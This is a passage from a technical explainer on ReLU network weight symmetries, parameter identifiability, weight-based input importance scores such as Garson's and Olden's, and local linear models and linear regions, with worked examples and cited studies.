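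- **Values that stay within a smaller space.** If h₂ is always twice h₁, the next layer can't tell the weights (3, 0) from (1, 1), because 3h₁ and h₁ + h₂ are the same.

Checking a network directly for all of these is impractical, so Grigsby and colleagues measured a related quantity, its functional dimension, which is the number of independent ways in which small changes to the parameters can change the function. They estimated it by calculating how the output at many random inputs responds to each parameter, putting the results in a matrix, and finding the matrix's rank. A 2-3-1 network has 13 parameters. But raising a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by 1% and reducing its output weight to match doesn't change the function. Each of the three hidden units allows one such independent change, so the functional dimension is at most 13 − 3 = 10. A value below this maximum means that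 the parameters can also be changed in some other independent way without affecting the function.

They drew 5,000 random starting weights for each of several architectures, with the input as wide as the hidden layers. These are the shares that reached the maximum:

| Width of the input and hidden layers | Three hidden layers | Five hidden layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
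| 15 | 66% | 5% |

Depth makes hidden symmetries much more common. Grigsby and colleagues suggest that in deeper networks, more units never switch on and more detail is lost on the way to the output. Width seems to make hidden symmetries rarer, but only when the input widens too. With five inputs throughout, the share of networks without hidden symmetries fell slightly as the hidden layers widened. The benefit in the table may arise because boundaries are more likely to cross each other when there are more input dimensions.

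The causes are still uncertain. Where many networks reached the maximum functional dimension, the others clustered at values below it, spaced by about the width of the network. A unit that never switches on should lower the functional dimension by twice the width, and a pair of units that are never on together should lower it by 1, so Grigsby and colleagues suspect the other two mechanisms. These networks were all untrained, and they left the question of how functional dimension changes during training for later work.

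### Which architectures have identifiable weights?

Grigsby and colleagues also proved that identifiable settings exist when every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input. Phuong and Lampert (2020) had earlier covered networks whose layers never get wider from one to the next. Many ordinary architectures fit neither description, such as one with a wide layer, then a narrow one, then another wide one.

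Grillo and Montúfar closed most of this gap in May 2026. Their theorem requires only that the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least two. Every such architecture has an open set of identifiable parameters. "Open" means that around each setting in the set there is a small region of settings that are identifiable too, so these aren't isolated flukes. They are identifiable among all possible settings, including non-generic ones, which is stronger than the earlier results. (Grillo and Montúfar also found that the 2023 construction does not appear to guarantee that all the boundary crossings it needs remain visible in the output. Their own proof keeps at least one unit per layer on throughout the relevant range, so that no later layer can erase a crossing.)

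The functional dimension of such an architecture, taken as the highest value that any of its parameter settings reaches, is therefore exactly the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. For the 2-3-1 network, this is 13 − 3 = 10. Deng and colleagues count how many functions are needed to approximate, within a given error, every function that an architecture with bounded weights can compute. For a 2-3-1 network, halving the permitted error multiplies this count by about 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Using the number of parameters as the exponent would give 2¹³ = 8,192.

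The "most" in the title of Grillo and Montúfar's paper refers to architectures, not to the parameter settings of a given architecture. Grillo and Montúfar leave open how large the set of identifiable settings is. They also leave open the case of layers with a single unit, but conjecture that some architectures with such a layer have no identifiable parameters.

### Redundancy with no unit to spare

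A tanh network with one hidden layer has redundancy beyond the simple symmetries only if it has more hidden units than it needs. Grillo and Montúfar proved that this does not hold for ReLU networks with at least two hidden layers, at least four units in the last hidden layer, and at least two units in every other layer, including the output. Each such architecture has an open set of weight settings in which every hidden unit is needed, yet a continuous family of different weights computes the same function.

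The redundancy comes from units that are always on. Let p and q be values from an earlier ReLU layer, so neither is ever negative, and consider two units and two outputs:

u₁ = ReLU(p + 2q), u₂ = ReLU(2p + q), y₁ = u₁, y₂ = u₂

Both ReLUs return their sums unchanged. If we replace the first unit with ReLU(3p + 3q), which equals u₁ + u₂, and subtract u₂ from it in y₁, the outputs stay the same, although the first unit's weights have changed from 1 and 2 to 3 and 3. Any small remixing of the two units also preserves the outputs if the output weights change to match. Both units are needed, because y₁ and y₂ depend on p and q in two different proportions and a single unit could supply only one. In the full theorem, other units in the same layer make the function nonlinear, and a count of dimensions shows that no smaller network can compute the same function.

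The same architecture also has an open set of identifiable weight settings. So identifiability depends on the particular weights as well as the architecture, and pruning a ReLU network to its smallest size does not guarantee that its weights are unique.

### How often are the weights unique with two hidden layers?

Gegenfurtner and colleagues found a surprisingly simple test for networks with two hidden layers, which they call three-layer networks because they count the output. The first hidden layer needs at least two units and must be no wider than the input. For generic weights, the signs of the weights and biases going into the second hidden layer then settle the matter. The parameters fail to be identifiable in exactly three situations:

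- Some second-layer unit has only negative weights and a negative bias, so it is always off.
- Some second-layer unit has only positive weights and a positive bias, so it is always on. Its bias can then change if the output bias makes up for it, as in network B for |x|.
- There is one first-layer unit from which every second-layer unit receives a positive weight, and all the other weights and biases going into the second layer are negative.

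In the last of these cases, the second layer hides where the first-layer unit switches on. A simple example is ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1). The inner unit switches on at x = 0, but the output stays at 0 until x reaches 1. ReLU(ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5) gives the same output as the first function for every x, although its inner unit switches on at x = 0.5.

Since only signs matter, the share of identifiable settings can be calculated by assuming that every sign is equally likely. With three units in each hidden layer, a second-layer unit has three weights and a bias, so there are 16 sign patterns, 14 of which mix positive and negative. The chance that all three units have mixed signs is (14/16)³, or about 67%. With ten units in each layer, it is about 99%. The hiding case is too rare to change either figure. Grigsby and colleagues measured only 48% for layers of ten units with one more hidden layer, though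 their method relies on sampled inputs and can only underestimate functional dimension.

Adding a third hidden layer can make a network unidentifiable even when every pair of neighbouring hidden layers is identifiable on its own. Gegenfurtner and colleagues constructed such networks. The earlier layers restrict the values that reach the last hidden layer to a range where its units are always on. This is the same problem as in the |x| example, except that here the network itself narrows the range, rather than the data. Checking a deep ReLU network two layers at a time therefore cannot establish that it is identifiable.

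Deciding whether two networks compute the same function can be hard. For generic networks that meet the width condition above, Gegenfurtner and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the network. If the first hidden layer can be wider than the input, the problem is coNP-hard, so no algorithm solves all such cases in polynomial time unless P = NP.

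### Comparing weights and reading them

Because of the simple symmetries, comparing raw weights between two networks makes little sense. Hidden unit 3 in one network need not correspond to hidden unit 3 in another. A weight of 5 in one network may have the same effect as a weight of 0.5 in another, and in tanh networks even the sign is arbitrary. Importance scores calculated from raw weights can therefore be arbitrary too. To compare networks, people have to match up their units first. Grigsby and colleagues cite research suggesting that networks trained from different starting points look far apart but may be close to each other once their units are reordered to match.

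Bona-Pellissier and colleagues argue that interpreting a hidden layer is more meaningful if the function permits only one set of weights. This is right, since otherwise a description of a hidden unit may apply to just one of many networks that compute the function. For an identifiable network, scaling the incoming weights of every ReLU unit to a total length of 1 and listing the units in a fixed order would leave exactly one possible list of numbers. But that list can still be illegible, so non-uniqueness is not the main obstacle to reading weights.

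The exclusive-or network shows how little this would help. Its function on the plane determines its weights, and under the convention all four incoming weights become about 0.71. These are no easier to read than the original four 1s, and they would still work equally well for "or" and "and". The cancelling network is also identifiable if its inputs can be any numbers, so its function fixes the 10 to 1 ratio between the weights of x₂ and x₁ in the first unit. That ratio is still badly misleading about inputs between 0 and 1.

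Fixing the scale of each hidden unit removes only a small fraction of a large network's weights and biases. For the clothing classifier, which has 256 hidden units, it would remove 256 of more than 200,000.

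## Can the importance of an input be calculated from the weights alone?

Most people who use a network don't need to understand every hidden unit and would be content with one number for how much each input matters. Since the early 1990s, researchers have proposed formulas that calculate such numbers from the weights, without running the network on any data.

The crudest formula adds up the sizes of the weights that leave each input. A user called rboire proposed it on a support forum of the software company SAS, arguing that all the later weights trace back to the same inputs. Two SAS employees advised against it, one of them because completely different sets of weights can produce the same model. For example, the network ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) depends on both inputs in the same way. Rewriting its first term as 0.01·ReLU(100x₁) leaves the function unchanged, but the formula now gives x₁ a score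 a hundred times that of x₂.

Two better-known scores, Garson's and Olden's, take the output weights into account as well.

### Garson's score and Olden's score

G. David Garson published his score in 1991. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, a common version works like this:

1. For each hidden unit, multiply the size of each incoming weight by the size of the unit's output weight, ignoring signs.
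2. Divide each product by the sum of the products for that unit. This gives every input a share of the unit, and the shares add up to 1.
3. Average each input's shares over all the hidden units. The scores then add up to 100%.

Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes (2021), in *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks*, write the sum of the shares as

cᵢ = Σⱼ ( |wᵢⱼvⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖⱼvⱼ| )

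In this formula |vⱼ| appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels, and the output weights multiplied in at step 1 have no effect on the result. A second version in circulation calculates the shares from the incoming weights alone, then multiplies each unit's shares by |vⱼ| before adding them up, so the output weights do count. One reason for the confusion may be that the 1991 article is hard to find. Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes describe it as unavailable and refer readers to later papers for the details.

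The two versions can give very different results for the same network. In the network ReLU(x₁) + 0.001·ReLU(x₂), x₁ has a thousand times the effect of x₂ wherever both hidden units are on. The first version assigns each input 50% of the importance, because each has one hidden unit to itself, while the second assigns x₁ 99.9%.

Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, recommended a simpler score, the connection weight approach. It multiplies the two weights on each path from an input to the output, keeps the signs, and adds up the products:

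Olden's score for input i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ

The blog post *Day32* (2017) calculates this sum for a trained network with three inputs and four hidden units. For x₁, the four products are 4.48, 2.15, 0.62 and 1.69, which add up to 8.94. Applying both versions of Garson's formula to the same weights gives the other two columns below.

| Input | Olden's score | Garson, output weights cancel | Garson, output weights count |
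| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 8.94 | 18% | 12% |
| x₂ | 63.30 | 57% | 65% |
| x₃ | 19.46 | 25% | 23% |

All three columns rank the inputs in the same order. But this network is an easy case, because its twelve products are all positive and so can't cancel each other.

R Documentation's *garson {NeuralNetTools}* describes two further limits of Garson's score. The score has no sign, so it can't show whether an input raises or lowers the output. It also misses "skip layers", which are direct connections from the inputs to the output. In the network 5x₁ + ReLU(x₂), it would give x₂ all of the importance.

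### The chain rule with the slopes left out

Olden's score is the chain-rule effect of an input, Σⱼ vⱼ·s′(zⱼ)·wᵢⱼ, with every slope s′(zⱼ) set to 1. This is the coefficient the input would have if the network had no activation functions. In a ReLU network, it is also the input's effect on the output for any observation that turns every hidden unit on, if one exists.

Olden's score is correct for the cancelling network, ReLU(x₁ + 10x₂) − ReLU(10x₂), because both of its units are on for all inputs between 0 and 1. The score is 1 for x₁ and 10 − 10 = 0 for x₂. Garson's score ignores signs, so the two weights on x₂ don't cancel. The share of x₂ is 10/11 in the first hidden unit and 1 in the second, which averages to about 95% for an input that has no effect. Both versions give this figure because both output weights have size 1.

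The three networks for |x| reverse the verdict. Olden's score for x is 1 − 1 = 0 in network A, 2 − 1 = 1 in B, and −2 + 1 = −1 in C, although all three compute the same function from −1 to 1. So depending on which of them training happened to find, x would appear irrelevant, helpful or harmful. (Garson's score is 100% every time, as it must be with only one input.)

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Olden's score for an input equals the sum of the function's slopes with respect to that input at two opposite extremes. When an observation is moved far enough in one direction, every hidden unit stays either on or off. When it is moved far enough the opposite way, the units that were on are off and the rest are on. (The exceptions are a few directions along which some unit's sum doesn't change.) Adding the slopes at the two extremes therefore counts every hidden unit exactly once, which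 gives Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ. The slopes at the far left and far right are 0 and 1 for network B, −1 and 0 for C, and −1 and 1 for A, so their scores are 1, −1 and 0. The score therefore depends on how the function behaves at extremes where there are usually no observations, and that is where the three networks differ.

The exclusive-or network and its two relatives, which have the same first layer but different output weights, do no better:

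| Function | Garson's score for x₁ and x₂ | Olden's score for x₁ and x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| exclusive-or | 50% and 50% | −1 and −1 |
| or | 50% and 50% | 0 and 0 |
| and | 50% and 50% | 1 and 1 |

Garson's method correctly gives the two inputs equal shares, since they are interchangeable in all three functions, but the shares don't distinguish these very different functions. Olden's score is zero for both inputs to "or", which suggests that neither matters. Both scores leave out the biases. The network for "or" is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). If the second bias were 0 instead of −1, the two units would cancel and the output would always be 0. Both scores would stay the same, but Olden's zeros would now be right and Garson's 50% shares would be wrong.

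Including the biases would help, but no formula works in general without some information about the data. A hidden unit that is always off for one hospital's patients may be on for some of another's, but any score calculated from the weights and biases alone is the same for both hospitals.

### Which scores survive a rescaling?

An importance score should at least be the same for two copies of a network that differ only by a symmetry. Olden's score passes this test when a ReLU unit is rescaled, because every product wᵢⱼvⱼ stays the same. The first version of Garson's score also passes, because it uses only ratios within a hidden unit. The second version fails because it gives x₁ and x₂ 50% each in ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), but 1% and 99% if the first term is written as the equivalent 0.01·ReLU(100x₁).

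So neither version of Garson's score is satisfactory for ReLU networks. The version that rescaling doesn't change counts every unit equally, even one that barely affects the output. The version that corrects this depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. For networks of tanh units, which don't allow rescaling, the second version is clearly better. The sign flips that tanh networks do allow don't change any of the scores.

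Changing an input's units is different because the data change along with the weights. If height is recorded in metres instead of centimetres and the weights on height are multiplied by 100 to compensate, the predictions stay the same. But Olden's score for height becomes 100 times larger, and Garson's also rises unless the weights on all the other inputs are zero. Standardizing the inputs to similar ranges before training removes this particular problem, and Song and Li (2019) note in *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* that this is already common practice.

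### Two simulation studies, opposite verdicts

Hand-made networks show that a score can fail, but not how often. An earlier comparison of eight methods, published in *Ecological Modelling*, used real data, for which nobody knows the true importance of the inputs. Olden and colleagues therefore simulated data from relationships they had defined, so they could compare each method's ranking of the inputs with the true ranking.

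Their own connection weight approach had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking, compared with 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods. It was also the only method that consistently ranked all the inputs correctly. The others identified only the first few important inputs, or none. Garson's score performed worst, although ecologists used it more than any other method.

Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, argued that most such comparisons shared methodological shortcomings. Fischer ran a simulation study designed to show how to avoid them, and found Garson's score preferable to Olden's in every sample. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, still wrote that Olden's method had outperformed Garson's in various simulations.

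Both results can be correct. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and a network computes

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) + 0.5·ReLU(x₂ + 1)

which equals |x₁| + 0.5x₂ + 0.5. A small change in x₁ always changes the output twice as much as the same change in x₂. Garson's score puts x₁ first, with 67% or 80% depending on the version. Olden's score is 0 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, so it ranks them the wrong way round. On the cancelling network, Olden's ranking is right and Garson's is wrong. A simulation with roughly linear effects, in which networks often spread an input over paths of opposite sign, would therefore favor Olden's score. One with effects that change direction would favor Garson's. Neither study's winner can be assumed to win on a new dataset, where the shape of the effects is usually what people are trying to find out.

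How the true ranking is defined also matters. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky trained a network with one hidden unit on four inputs whose correlations with the target were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The first input was enough for perfect performance, but the average weights over 100 training runs were 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01. With a single hidden unit, both Garson's and Olden's scores are proportional to these weights, apart from signs, so the second and third inputs would get about 40% of the total.

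Mozer and Smolensky also measured the relevance of each input by how much the network's error on the training data grew when they removed it. The increase was 5.36 for the first input and close to zero for the rest. The weights therefore look good if true importance in a simulation is defined as how strongly each input correlates with the target, but bad if it is defined as how much the network needs each input. *Data mining of inputs*, Gedeon's study of predicting forest types, makes a similar distinction: an input with a small but unique contribution can be more significant than one with a larger contribution that duplicates another input.

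In a simulation, a score's ranking of the inputs can differ from the true ranking because the network learned little, even if the score describes that network perfectly. In one of Song and Li's simulated datasets, 64 of 784 inputs were relevant, but the two classes differed only in how much those inputs varied, not in their averages. A network trained on all 784 inputs misclassified 49% of new observations, which is hardly better than guessing. Song and Li's selection method, which starts from such a network, kept only 23 of the 64 relevant inputs. They found that the initial network was too inaccurate to show which inputs mattered.

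Statisticians had doubts about this literature long before Fischer. Sarle (1997), in *Neural Network FAQ, part 2 of 7*, linked to a bibliography on measuring the importance of inputs but warned, "don't believe everything you read in those papers". Sarle considered the question too long to answer in the FAQ and referred readers to a separate document. One of the SAS employees on the forum cited the same document when advising against scores based on weights.

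### Retraining the network

A second training run on the same data usually gives different scores, so a ranking from a single run partly reflects chance.

Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes trained a network to predict the weekly level of radon, a radioactive gas, in an underground physics laboratory in Spain from the levels in the previous 12 weeks. The network has 55 hidden ReLU units. They trained it ten times and plotted the range of each score over the runs. Both scores were highest for the most recent week, and Olden's fell faster for earlier weeks. The agreement is some reassurance, but the test was easy because any sensible score would have put last week first. Repeating last week's level gives a typical error of 11.42, against 10.51 for the network. The ten best architectures in their search, with 12 to 14 inputs and 45 to 95 hidden units, were nearly tied, with errors from 10.51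 to 10.63. The researchers calculated the scores only for the best one, so the ranking of the earlier weeks could depend on a choice that hardly affected accuracy.

Song and Li tested a harder case with their method, SurvNet. It trains a network, removes the least important inputs, continues training, and repeats this until few of the remaining inputs are likely to be irrelevant. To estimate how many irrelevant inputs remain, it adds artificial inputs that have no connection to the target. They ran it 25 times on 784-pixel images of handwritten 4s and 9s. It selected about 114 pixels per run, and two runs shared on average about 77% of their selected pixels. When they used the same artificial inputs in every run, the overlap rose only to 79%, so most of the variation came from training.

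The instability also affects SurvNet's scores, which measure how sensitive the loss is to each input, averaged over the training data. Neighboring pixels carry much of the same information, and different networks can reasonably use different ones. But weight-based scores can also differ between networks whose outputs on the data are identical. In the |x| example, Olden's score ranges from −1 to 1 across such networks, whereas a score calculated from their outputs on those data would stay the same.

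Averaging over many training runs makes a ranking steadier, but the average may not describe any of the networks. If training found networks B and C equally often, Olden's score for x would average 0, which would wrongly suggest that |x| doesn't depend on x.

### Deeper networks

Olden's score extends to more layers by multiplying the weights along each path from the input to the output, then adding up the products. Greenwell and colleagues mention a different method, by Gedeon. It uses only the weights up to the second hidden layer, for simplicity and speed, but can still be slow for large networks.

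Song and Li think that weight-based measures are unlikely to work well in deeper networks, because a hidden unit's outgoing weights do not reflect its importance when the unit is inactive, with a slope at or near zero. The argument is good, but it also applies to networks with one hidden layer, as the "or" network shows. Depth makes the problem worse because a path carries an effect only when every ReLU unit along it is on, while the score always counts the path in full. If each unit were on for half of the observations, independently of the others, a path through one hidden layer would carry an effect for half of the observations, and a path through five would carry one for 1 observation in 32.

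A later layer can also close a path for good:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₂)) + 100·ReLU(−3·ReLU(x₁) − 1)

The last unit has a negative weight and a negative bias, so it is always off and x₁ has no effect on the output for any observation. But the product of the weights on x₁'s path is 1·(−3)·100 = −300, compared with 1 for x₂.

Mozer and Smolensky listed several reasons why a unit with large outgoing weights may still have little influence. Its effects may cancel out, the units it feeds may be saturated, or those units may have small outgoing weights themselves. The unit's own value may also hardly vary, in which case a constant could replace it. They concluded that a unit's importance should be measured by how well the network performs without it, which requires data.

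Other researchers include the slopes in their calculations. Mak and Blanning (1998) used a measure that approximates the rate of change of the output with respect to each input, and applied it to the introduction of new products. *Feature Saliency Measures*, a survey of the field, describes two philosophies, one based on derivatives and the other on the relative size of the weights that leave each input. The derivative-based methods need observations at which to calculate the slopes.

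### When the weights are enough

Weight-based scores have an advantage for someone who has a model file but no data, for example because the patient records used to train it are confidential. They also take very little computation, although this matters less than it used to. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, note that derivative-based and similar methods need only one regular pass through the network and one modified backward pass for each observation.

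Olden's score works best when the network is nearly linear. If the slope of every hidden unit is about the same for all observations, the true effect of each input is the score times that slope, and the ranking is correct. A sigmoid's slope falls only from 0.25 to about 0.20 as its sum moves from 0 to 1 or −1. So if a sigmoid network's weights are small enough to keep all the sums between −1 and 1, the score ranks the inputs well unless two inputs are nearly tied or large products cancel. Anyone with the data can check that the sums stay in this range, and sometimes the weights, biases and known limits of the inputs are enough to establish it without the data.

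There is also an exact result for some ReLU networks. Suppose the network has one hidden layer, its hidden biases are all 0, and every observation is as likely as its mirror image with all signs reversed. Each hidden unit with nonzero weights is then on for half of the observations (ignoring those exactly on its boundary), so an input's average effect is exactly half of Olden's score. In network A for |x|, the average effect and the score are both 0, although the effect is 1 or −1 for every observation other than 0.

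A more cautious use of the weights works for any data. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units never have a slope above 1, so in a network with one hidden layer the effect of input i can never be larger in size than

Σⱼ |wᵢⱼvⱼ|

This is Garson's numerator without the division. If it comes to 0.001 for an input that ranges from 0 to 1, changing that input can never move the output by more than 0.001, whatever the other inputs are. So the weights alone can prove that an input is unimportant. Large weights don't prove that an input is important, though, because in the cancelling network the limit for x₂ is 20 but its actual effect is 0.

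### Looking for interactions in the weights

Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, use the weights to address a narrower question, which inputs may interact. Two inputs interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other, as in exclusive-or. Their method, neural interaction detection, relies on the fact that nonlinear activation functions create interactions between inputs that feed into the same hidden unit.

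In a network with one hidden layer, x₁ and x₂ can't interact if no hidden unit has nonzero weights from both, because the network is then a sum of terms that each contain at most one of them. If some hidden unit combines them, they may interact. Nearly every unit in a fully connected network combines all the inputs, so Tsang and colleagues use a penalty during training that pushes unneeded weights towards zero, then rank the candidate interactions that remain.

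The strength of a candidate pair in hidden unit j is

|vⱼ| · min(|w₁ⱼ|, |w₂ⱼ|)

and the method adds this up over the hidden units. The smaller of the two weights counts because an interaction needs both inputs. In deeper networks, products of the absolute weights in the later layers take the place of |vⱼ|. They serve as an upper limit on how much the unit can influence the output. In the exclusive-or network, the pair scores 1 in the first hidden unit and 2 in the second, for a total of 3.

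The method can also find interactions among three or more inputs. Ten inputs have 1,013 possible combinations of two or more, and the number roughly doubles with each additional input. For each hidden unit, the method sorts the incoming weights by size and considers only the top two inputs, then the top three, and so on, which gives at most nine candidates per unit for ten inputs. Tsang and colleagues report that the method detected interactions about as well as, or significantly better than, the leading methods at the time, depending on the kind of interaction.

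The pairs in the ranking are still only candidates for interactions. In the cancelling network, x₁ and x₂ score 1 as a pair because the first hidden unit combines them, although they don't interact when both are between 0 and 1. The method can also miss inputs that first meet in a later layer, because it looks for meeting points in the first hidden layer. In ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1), no first-layer unit receives both inputs, but they interact in the second layer. Raising x₂ from 0 to 1 increases the output by 1 when x₁ is 1, but doesn't change it when x₁ is 0.

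## Why does an input matter for one observation and not for another?

A score calculated from the weights gives an input the same importance for every observation. But a single hidden unit is enough to make an input matter for one observation and not for another:

f(x, g) = ReLU(x + 10g − 10)

Let x run from 0 to 10 and let g be either 0 or 1. For example, x could be the dose of a drug, and g could record whether a patient has the receptor that the drug acts on.

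| x | g | Sum in the hidden unit | Output | Change in output if x rises by 1 | Output if g switches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a patient with the receptor and a dose of 4, the output changes one for one with the dose. For a patient with the same dose but no receptor, the sum is −6. Even the maximum dose would raise it only to 0, so changing the dose has no effect on the output. Having the receptor raises the output by 4 at a dose of 4 but does not change it at a dose of 0.

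The weights are 1 and 10 and the bias is −10 in every row, so Garson's score would give g 91% of the importance and x 9% for every patient. But on these inputs the network's output is always x·g, so the effect of each input depends on the value of the other and can't be described by a single number.

### Off, saturated, curved or dependent on other inputs

In the drug example, x has no effect when g is 0 because the hidden unit is off. Sigmoid and tanh units never switch off completely, but they can saturate, which means that the unit's sum is so far from zero that the activation function is almost flat. Take

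f(x, g) = sigmoid(10x + 10g − 5)

where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. If g is 0, raising x from 0 to 1 lifts the output from 0.007 to 0.993. If g is 1, the output is already 0.993 when x is 0, and raising x to 1 adds less than 0.007.

A ReLU unit that is off contributes nothing to the output, but a saturated sigmoid unit can contribute almost its full output weight. When x and g are both 1, lowering either of them to 0 hardly changes the output, yet lowering both brings it down to 0.007. Someone who changed one input at a time would conclude that neither matters. (Methods for scoring the inputs of a single observation disagree partly because of cases like this.)

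An input can lose its effect because a unit is off or saturated. The input's own value may have put the unit in that state, in which case the input's effect is curved, or the values of other inputs may have done so, in which case there is an interaction. In ReLU(x − 5), x has an effect only above 5, which is curvature because no other input reaches the unit. In the drug example, g alone determines whether the unit can respond to x, which is an interaction.

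An additive model allows curvature but no interaction. It has the form

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where each function fᵢ can be any curve. In an additive model of blood pressure, ten more years of age might add 3 points at age 30 and 8 points at age 60. But they would add 8 points for every 60-year-old, whether or not the person smokes. So if two observations have the same value of an input and that input's effect differs between them, curvature cannot be the explanation and the model must contain an interaction. If they have different values of the input, it could be either.

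In a multilayer perceptron, an input's effect usually depends on both its own value and the values of the other inputs. All the inputs to a hidden unit contribute to the same sum, so a change in any one of them can switch the unit on or off and change the effect of every input to it. In the exclusive-or network, the effect of x₂ changes from 1 to −1 when x₁ + x₂ passes 1, regardless of which input raised the sum.

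### An exact linear model for every observation

The exact account of how effects vary in ReLU networks of any depth starts from the activation pattern, the list of which hidden units are on or off for a given observation. For a fixed pattern, each unit either passes on its sum or outputs 0, so no nonlinear step remains.

To write this down for a network with L hidden layers, let D₁(x) be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit of the first hidden layer that is on for the observation x and a 0 for every unit that is off. Multiplying the layer's sums by this matrix has the same result as applying the ReLU. With a matrix of this kind for each layer, the network becomes

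h₁ = D₁(x)(W₀x + b₀)

h₂ = D₂(x)(W₁h₁ + b₁)

and so on up to h_L, followed by the output

f(x) = W_L h_L + b_L

Substituting each line into the next and collecting everything that multiplies x gives the local coefficients:

W_L D_L(x) W_{L−1} ⋯ W₁ D₁(x) W₀

Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) state this as a theorem in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* and call the result a local linear model. If every unit is on, each D matrix is the identity, and the formula gives the end-to-end matrix of the same network without activation functions. Each zero on the diagonal of a D matrix removes the paths through one hidden unit. Each observation therefore has an exact linear model built from the same network weights, but the paths removed can differ between observations.

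The biases pass through the same matrices and add up to a local intercept, which also varies between observations. This intercept can matter more than the coefficients. Druc, Wooldridge and colleagues (2023), in *SPECXAI*, trained a network to reproduce pictures of rotated squares. In the version with biases, the intercept produced most of the square and the coefficients only corrected its edges. They also calculated such local models for large image classifiers.

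*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) uses a network with two hidden layers that is small enough to check by hand. All its biases are 0.

h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), h₃ = ReLU(−x₂)

u₁ = ReLU(−h₁ + h₂ − h₃), u₂ = ReLU(h₂), u₃ = ReLU(h₃)

output = u₁ − u₂ + u₃

| Observation (x₁, x₂) | First layer | Second layer | Local model | Output |
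| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 2) | on, on, off | on, on, off | −x₁ | −1 |
| (2, 1) | on, on, off | off, on, off | −x₂ | −1 |
| (−1, 2) | off, on, off | on, on, off | 0 | 0 |

The observations (1, 2) and (2, 1) get the same output for different reasons. At (1, 2), u₁ equals x₂ − x₁ and u₂ equals x₂, so x₂ cancels and the output is −x₁. At (2, 1), u₁ is off, so x₁ no longer affects the output and nothing cancels the x₂ in u₂, which makes the output −x₂. For positive inputs, this network returns minus the smaller of the two, so only the smaller one has an effect.

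### A network with 22 linear regions

All the input points that share an activation pattern form a linear region, on which the network is exactly linear. Each unit adds one condition, that its sum is above zero if the unit is on or below zero if it is off. Within the region this sum is a linear function of the inputs, so the region is a polygon when the network has two inputs and has flat faces when it has more. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) includes a proof that the regions are convex. So if two observations lie in the same region, the same linear model holds at every point on the straight line between them.

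Sudjianto and colleagues built a toy network to show how layers cut up the input space. It has two inputs between −1 and 1, two units in the first hidden layer and four in the second. The sums in the first layer are

z₁ = (x₂ − x₁)/√2 and z₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

The boundaries of these two units are the diagonals of the square, which split it into four triangles. The second layer responds differently in each triangle. Its four units all have a bias of −0.3, and their weights on the two first-layer units are (1, ¼), (½, ⅓), (⅓, ½) and (¼, 1).

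- **Bottom triangle.** Both first-layer units are off, so the second layer receives only zeros. The output is constant, and there is 1 region.
- **Left triangle.** Only the z₁ unit is on. The four second-layer units switch on one after another, when z₁ reaches 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. These four parallel cuts make 5 regions.
- **Right triangle.** Only the z₂ unit is on, and four parallel cuts again make 5 regions.
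- **Top triangle.** Both first-layer units are on. The four cuts now run in different directions and cross one another, which makes 11 regions.

The total is 22. In the left triangle, the output depends only on the difference between the inputs, so raising both by the same amount does not change it. In the right triangle, the output depends only on their sum. In the bottom triangle, neither input matters. Near the centre of the square, neither input matters in any triangle, because the sums there are too small to switch on a second-layer unit.

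Most of the 2⁶ = 64 on/off patterns of six units can't occur. In the left triangle, for instance, the fourth second-layer unit can't be on while the first is off, because the fourth turns on only when z₁ is above 1.2 and the first turns on once z₁ is above 0.3.

Some researchers instead count the largest connected areas on which the function is linear, which may combine several activation patterns. The flat areas around the centre of the square would then merge into one. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions in common use. For their small network, the count ranges from 3 to 7 depending on the definition, so counts from different papers are often not comparable.

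### How many regions do trained networks use?

The number of possible regions grows very quickly with the size of a network, and listing them all is rarely feasible. Stargalla and colleagues proved that exact counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless a widely believed conjecture is false. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard. Researchers therefore count only the regions that contain observations, or all the regions in a small part of the input space.

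In four networks, Sudjianto and colleagues counted the regions that contained training data. The network for house prices had two hidden layers of 20 units, and the others had four layers of 40.

| Dataset | Inputs | Training observations | Regions they occupy | Regions with only one observation or one class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated wave | 1 | 1,600 | 64 | not reported |
| Simulated circles | 2 | 1,600 | 530 | 84.9% |
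| Boston house prices | 13 | about 400 | 155 | 52.9% |
| Credit applications (FICO) | 35 | about 7,900 | 7,423 | 98.2% |

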